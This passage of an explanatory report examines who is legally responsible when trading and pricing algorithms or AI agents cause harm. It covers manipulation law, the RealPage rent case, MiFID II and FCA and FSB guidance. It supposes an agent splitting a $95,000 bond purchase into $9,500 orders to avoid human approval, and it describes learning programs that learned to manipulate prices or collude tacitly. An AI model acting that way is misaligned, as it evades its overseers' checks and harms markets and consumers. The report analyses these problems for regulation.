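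Language models did most of the sorting and the researchers checked doubtful cases, so the counts are approximate. The search also could not cover unpublished models inside central banks. But even a simulator with live data would face the Lucas critique, because the latest figures would reflect how people had behaved under the old policy.

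## Who is responsible when no person made the decision?

A program cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so the law has to connect its actions to a company or a person. This is usually possible because the firm that runs a program is liable for what the program does, even if nobody approved the action. Knight Capital paid $12 million over orders that no employee had wanted to send. The connection is harder to make when an offence requires an intention or an agreement, when several companies and managers share the work of building and running a system, or when prices crash even though every program in the market followed the rules.

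### Manipulation that nobody planned

American law defines several kinds of market manipulation by the trader's purpose. The Securities Exchange Act forbids trading that moves a share price in order to get others to buy or sell. The Commodity Exchange Act's ban on spoofing depends on the trader's intent to cancel the order. If a person designed the strategy, prosecutors can look for intent in the design. A jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015 after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted large orders to act as decoys.

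Convicting a programmer is harder than convicting a trader. Jitesh Thakkar's firm wrote software for Navinder Sarao, the trader who spoofed the E-mini market on the day of the 2010 crash. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

A learning program may manipulate a market without anyone having designed it to. The program in Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulation learned to manipulate a price although its programmers had specified only a reward. If a firm ran a program like this in an American market, prosecutors would have no instruction to show a jury, but they could still try to prove what the staff knew later. One CFTC rule covers reckless as well as deliberate manipulation, so a firm that noticed the pattern and left the program running would be at legal risk. A firm that never looked might be safer, which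 gives firms a reason not to look unless other rules require them to.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation mainly by its effect. An order or trade can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an abnormal or artificial price. A trader can defend the order or trade by showing legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice, but a regulator does not have to prove intent before it fines the firm. The regulation explicitly covers orders placed by algorithms. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. An algorithm's lack of intent is therefore mainly a problem for American law and for criminal prosecutions in Europe, which generally require intent.

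Effects can also be hard to prove. On a real exchange, unlike in a simulation, nobody knows an asset's true value, so a regulator would have to infer the artificial price from the pattern of orders.

Courts sometimes have to decide what a program's owner knew. In April 2017 a fault emptied the order book of Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. A program run by the trading firm B2C2 then sold ether, at about 250 times the market rate, to customers whose positions the exchange was closing. The programmer had set that price as a placeholder for when market data was unavailable. Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2 sued, and Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld its victory in 2020. To decide whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake, the judges asked what the programmer had known and found nothing that counted against him. This method works for a program that does only what its author wrote,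 but it is much less useful for one that has changed its own strategy since launch.

### Cartels without an agreement

Cartel law requires some form of agreement. In the United States that means a contract, combination or conspiracy. In the EU it means an agreement or a "concerted practice", which is looser but still involves some contact between competitors. Sellers who watch one another's prices and separately decide to keep their own high break neither law. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to using an algorithm to fix prices, but he and his competitors had agreed on the prices first. The Q-learning programs in the pricing game had no such contact. If two real sellers ran them, the punishments the researchers observed would not by themselves prove an offence.

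Competitors can be held responsible for colluding through a shared supplier. In a 2016 case about Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system, the operator had told travel agencies that it was capping online discounts at 3%. The European Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in the collusion, unless they had publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it. Buying the same product is not enough on its own. In 2025 an American appeals court rejected a claim that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had restrained trade by licensing the same pricing software.

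The case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, concerned the data that competitors supplied. The US Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their leases, and that its software used this information to recommend rents to competing landlords. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject the recommendations. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement, subject to a judge's approval, under which RealPage would:

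- stop using competitors' non-public data when its software recommends a rent
- train its models only on non-public data that is at least 12 months old
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents
- accept a monitor appointed by the court

RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine to the department. In a separate lawsuit by tenants, more than 20 landlords and managers agreed to pay over $140 million in total. The department's settlement did not resolve whether the software had broken the law, and it allows RealPage to sell a program that learns from public rents.

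New York is one of two states that have gone further. A law in force there since 15 December 2025 forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents based on recommendations from software that collects and analyses data from several landlords. The ban applies even if the data are public, and a plaintiff need not prove that the landlords made a deal among themselves. RealPage sued in November 2025 to challenge the law as a restriction on speech. A separate New York law requires sellers to tell consumers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

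California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law prohibits using one as part of a conspiracy or coercing someone into adopting its recommended price. It also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

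If two Californian petrol stations bought the same software and it raised their margins, as may have happened in Germany, the software would probably count as a common pricing algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to show conspiracy or coercion. If each station had its own supplier and the programs learned not to undercut each other, California's new provisions would not apply. The New York rule is stricter but covers only housing. Neither state has banned the kind of tacit collusion that pricing programs learned in the laboratory.

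### Which firm, and which manager?

MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The definition covers both fixed formulas and AI agents that place a firm's share orders. Article 17 requires the firm to have controls that keep its systems from sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market.

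A more detailed regulation, RTS 6, requires somebody designated by senior management to authorise each program before launch and after every substantial update. The firm has to test the program, limit the price, value and number of its orders, and monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. It remains fully responsible for software it buys from others. These rules are hard to apply to a learning program because it changes its strategy a little after every trade. If no single change is substantial, the person who authorised the program may later be responsible for a strategy that nobody has authorised.

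The American market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be errors or duplicates. The duty is the same whether a person, a formula or an AI agent sent the order. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule.

Futures markets have lighter rules. In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have required risk controls, testing, and the registration of more firms that trade for themselves. Firms objected most to a requirement to keep their source code available for officials to inspect without a subpoena. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020. The principles that replaced it put the main duty on exchanges, which must apply their own checks to electronic orders and report significant disruptions.

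Britain also holds individuals to account. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the FCA can penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulators need not show that the manager intended the result. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the suppliers behind a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

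Which manager answers for an AI system is less clear. The regulators have declined to create a dedicated role for it, so Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects attention to fall on the head of operations, who usually runs the technology. Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that lawyers wanted the FCA to fill gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures. The FCA addressed some of these gaps in October. It considers it good practice for managers to take responsibility for the risks of AI in their area from the design stage, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). They need not be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge what they are told.

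In the Bank of England's 2026 survey, third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for the highly material systems. A contract can determine who bears the cost, but it doesn't transfer the regulatory duty, and a manager who has only the vendor's word may struggle to show that they took reasonable steps. Insurance may not protect the firm either. American Banker cites a finding that American lawsuits about generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies leave significant gaps in cover.

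### When the customer brings the agent

More parties are involved when a small investor connects an AI agent to a brokerage account. The investor chooses the goal, an AI company builds the model, and the broker carries out the order. On 23 June 2026, Representatives Foster and Sherman, two Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, and six colleagues wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about such accounts (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked about the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and "AI agents themselves" (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). They also asked whether existing law was sufficient or Congress should act.

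The letter contained 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, found no public reply by 13 August.

Existing law partly answers this question. The market access rule requires the broker to block orders above the customer's credit limit, whoever or whatever sent them. An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot be legally responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares, and ordered the airline to pay.

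Responsibility for advice is harder to assign. American brokers must act in a small investor's best interest when they recommend a trade, but a broker that only executes an order has made no recommendation. The AI company may say that it supplied a general tool, and the customer may not have known about the trade until afterward. If the AI agent followed the customer's instructions and lost money, the customer would probably bear the loss.

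### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. In finance, the list includes judging whether people are creditworthy and assessing risk or setting prices for their life and health insurance. It does not include trading or setting shop prices or rents. A bank must therefore meet the Act's standards for documentation, data and human oversight when it uses a model to decide who gets a loan, but not when it uses one to trade bonds, however large the trades.

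Other parts of the Act still matter a little. It bans some manipulative uses of AI, usually requires firms to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and places duties on suppliers of general-purpose models. The largest suppliers must assess systemic risks from their models, which could in principle include thousands of customers trading alike. Simple fixed formulas largely fall outside the Act's definition of AI, so it would not apply to the sellers of the $23.7 million book. Legislators left trading to financial law, so MiFID II matters more.

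### Guidance for AI agents

In April 2026, the OCC and two other American agencies issued bank guidance that leaves out AI agents. It replaced a 2011 framework that had no such exclusion. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old framework. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

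A bank's duty to operate safely still covers its agents. KPMG (2026) explains that examiners can still criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The exclusion mostly removes a description of good practice, and American Banker concludes that bankers will have to work out good practice for themselves.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published 12 draft practices on 10 June 2026. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes them as a voluntary menu, not an international standard. The draft suggested limits on what AI agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above a threshold. It also suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to CNA.

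The final version of 15 October dropped that comparison. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should instead recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The new text calls for closer oversight of riskier uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

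Suppose a firm requires a person to approve any purchase above $10,000, and a software agent has to buy $95,000 of bonds without delay. The agent could place ten orders of $9,500 without triggering the rule. An employee who did this would know they were evading approval, but the agent might only have found the quickest permitted route, so the firm also needs a limit on total purchases.

The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes them as 20 short case studies on consumers, governance and resilience that create no new requirements. Firms are responsible for the AI that they build, buy or deploy. The FCA found that some had introduced AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports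 that staff had no clear way to escalate problems when they appeared. The FCA also warned firms against relying too much on a human to catch errors. If that person keeps having to intervene, the firm should consider changing the system.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published a month later, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA does not supervise most technology companies, so it will have less power to enforce those expectations on them. The FCA also plans to develop a framework with industry, other regulators and AI laboratories for identifying an agent, what authority a customer has given it, and who is accountable.

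### Every program passes and the market fails

These rules and guidelines mostly apply to each firm separately. Suppose that ten firms each have a program that sells $50 million of a share once it has fallen 5%. Each firm tests its own program and finds that the sale would lower the price by another 0.4%, for a total fall of 5.4%, which is harmless. If all ten sell together, they lower the price by about 4%, and the total fall of 9% triggers other programs set to act at 8%. Under RTS 6, each firm must not contribute to a disorderly market, but no firm can check that it complies without knowing what the other nine will do.

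*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025), an early concept paper, proposes a register of important algorithms, licences for their builders and operators, and compulsory automatic shut-offs. The argument for partial coverage is based on counting pairs of programs. A market with N programs has N × (N − 1) / 2 possible pairs, so 100 programs make 4,950. If a register made ten of them visible, the other 90 would form 4,005 pairs, 19% fewer. If it made 70 visible, the other 30 would form 435 pairs, 91% fewer than the original total.

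The count treats every pair as equally dangerous, which is doubtful in a financial market. Programs there interact through a shared price, and one large seller can matter more than a thousand small ones. That favours a register, since a short list of big traders might cover most of the risk. But it would miss a crowd of small traders like Wang and Saxena's simulated agents. Detecting that crowd would require the register to include which model each agent runs on. The register would also describe each program only as it was on the day of registration, and a learning program keeps changing.

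Chiodo and Müller suggest a shut-off that would have stopped Knight when its trading passed $1 million a minute. Knight traded so much that this limit would have stopped it on any ordinary morning. A threshold based on each firm's usual activity would be more practical. Chiodo and Müller accept that most companies would object to a register that revealed trade secrets, and the fate of Regulation AT suggests that the objection would be powerful.

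Regulators can already see more than the paper implies. In the EU and Britain, a firm that reports a trade must identify any algorithm that made the investment decision or executed the trade, so supervisors can later trace a sale to a particular program. The firm does not have to disclose which AI model the program uses, and if a small investor's own AI agent chose the trade, the firm would probably name only the investor. The FCA is building an AI agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms that report such trades, according to The Paypers.

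Joint testing would be a way to look for the problem in advance. The Bank of England tried it with human decisions in 2023 and 2024, when it asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same market shock. It combined their answers and asked again. It found that some firms were counting on loans that their banks did not intend to make.

The same method could work for programs. In the example, a supervisor would ask each firm what its program would do after a 5% fall, add up the sales, and then ask about a 9% fall. Firms would have to reveal only their programs' responses, not their code. The Bank's Project Logos, described earlier, tests simulated investors, so it can identify dangerous conditions but not the firms whose programs would react together. The FCA's live tests of AI involve real firms but examine each firm's system separately. Joint tests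 could still be inaccurate, because language models may answer differently on another day and a firm might submit a more cautious program than the one it uses.

### The case for keeping the present rules

British regulators mostly think they have enough law. FOW (2026) quotes an FCA official as saying that the regulator is "not going to introduce new regulations for AI". In October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs that he was not asking for new powers, although he thought Parliament might eventually have to decide whether general AI tools that inform investors should be regulated. On 30 October the FCA and three other regulators issued a joint statement on personal AI agents. According to Legal 500, the statement makes clear that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

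The best argument for this position is that the law already applies to the outcome, however the firm produced it. Knight broke an existing rule, so a new one about algorithms would not obviously have helped. Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee made a similar point in November, when he compared AI agents with the older problem of delegating to people whose interests differ from one's own. He expected agents to create new dangers but did not call for new regulation.

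Detailed rules also become outdated quickly. In its response to the FSB's draft, GFMA (2026), a trade association of large financial firms, asked for technology-neutral principles and warned against turning examples into prescriptions. Its members would bear the cost of stricter rules, but the FSB's experience supports their position, since the FSB's comparison with employees lasted only four months.

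This argument is convincing for attribution, because the duties on firms and managers do not depend on a human decision, and most of what is missing is guidance on how to meet them. It is weaker for American manipulation law, where Congress could adopt a test based on effects, like the European one.

Tacit collusion is harder to prohibit, because a court cannot sensibly order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road. A narrower rule could forbid programs to base their prices on rivals' past prices, since the Q-learning programs set almost competitive prices when they had no memory. But the rule would also stop a shop from matching a discount its neighbour offered yesterday, and firms could get around it by using other data.

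The argument fails for interactions between firms, because no firm can be expected to prevent a danger that only the whole market's data would reveal. The FCA says firms' duty to report major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, which could help without a new law. Supervisors would learn little from one report that an agent sold too much and stopped in time, but ten such reports about the same minute would show them which programs had reacted together.
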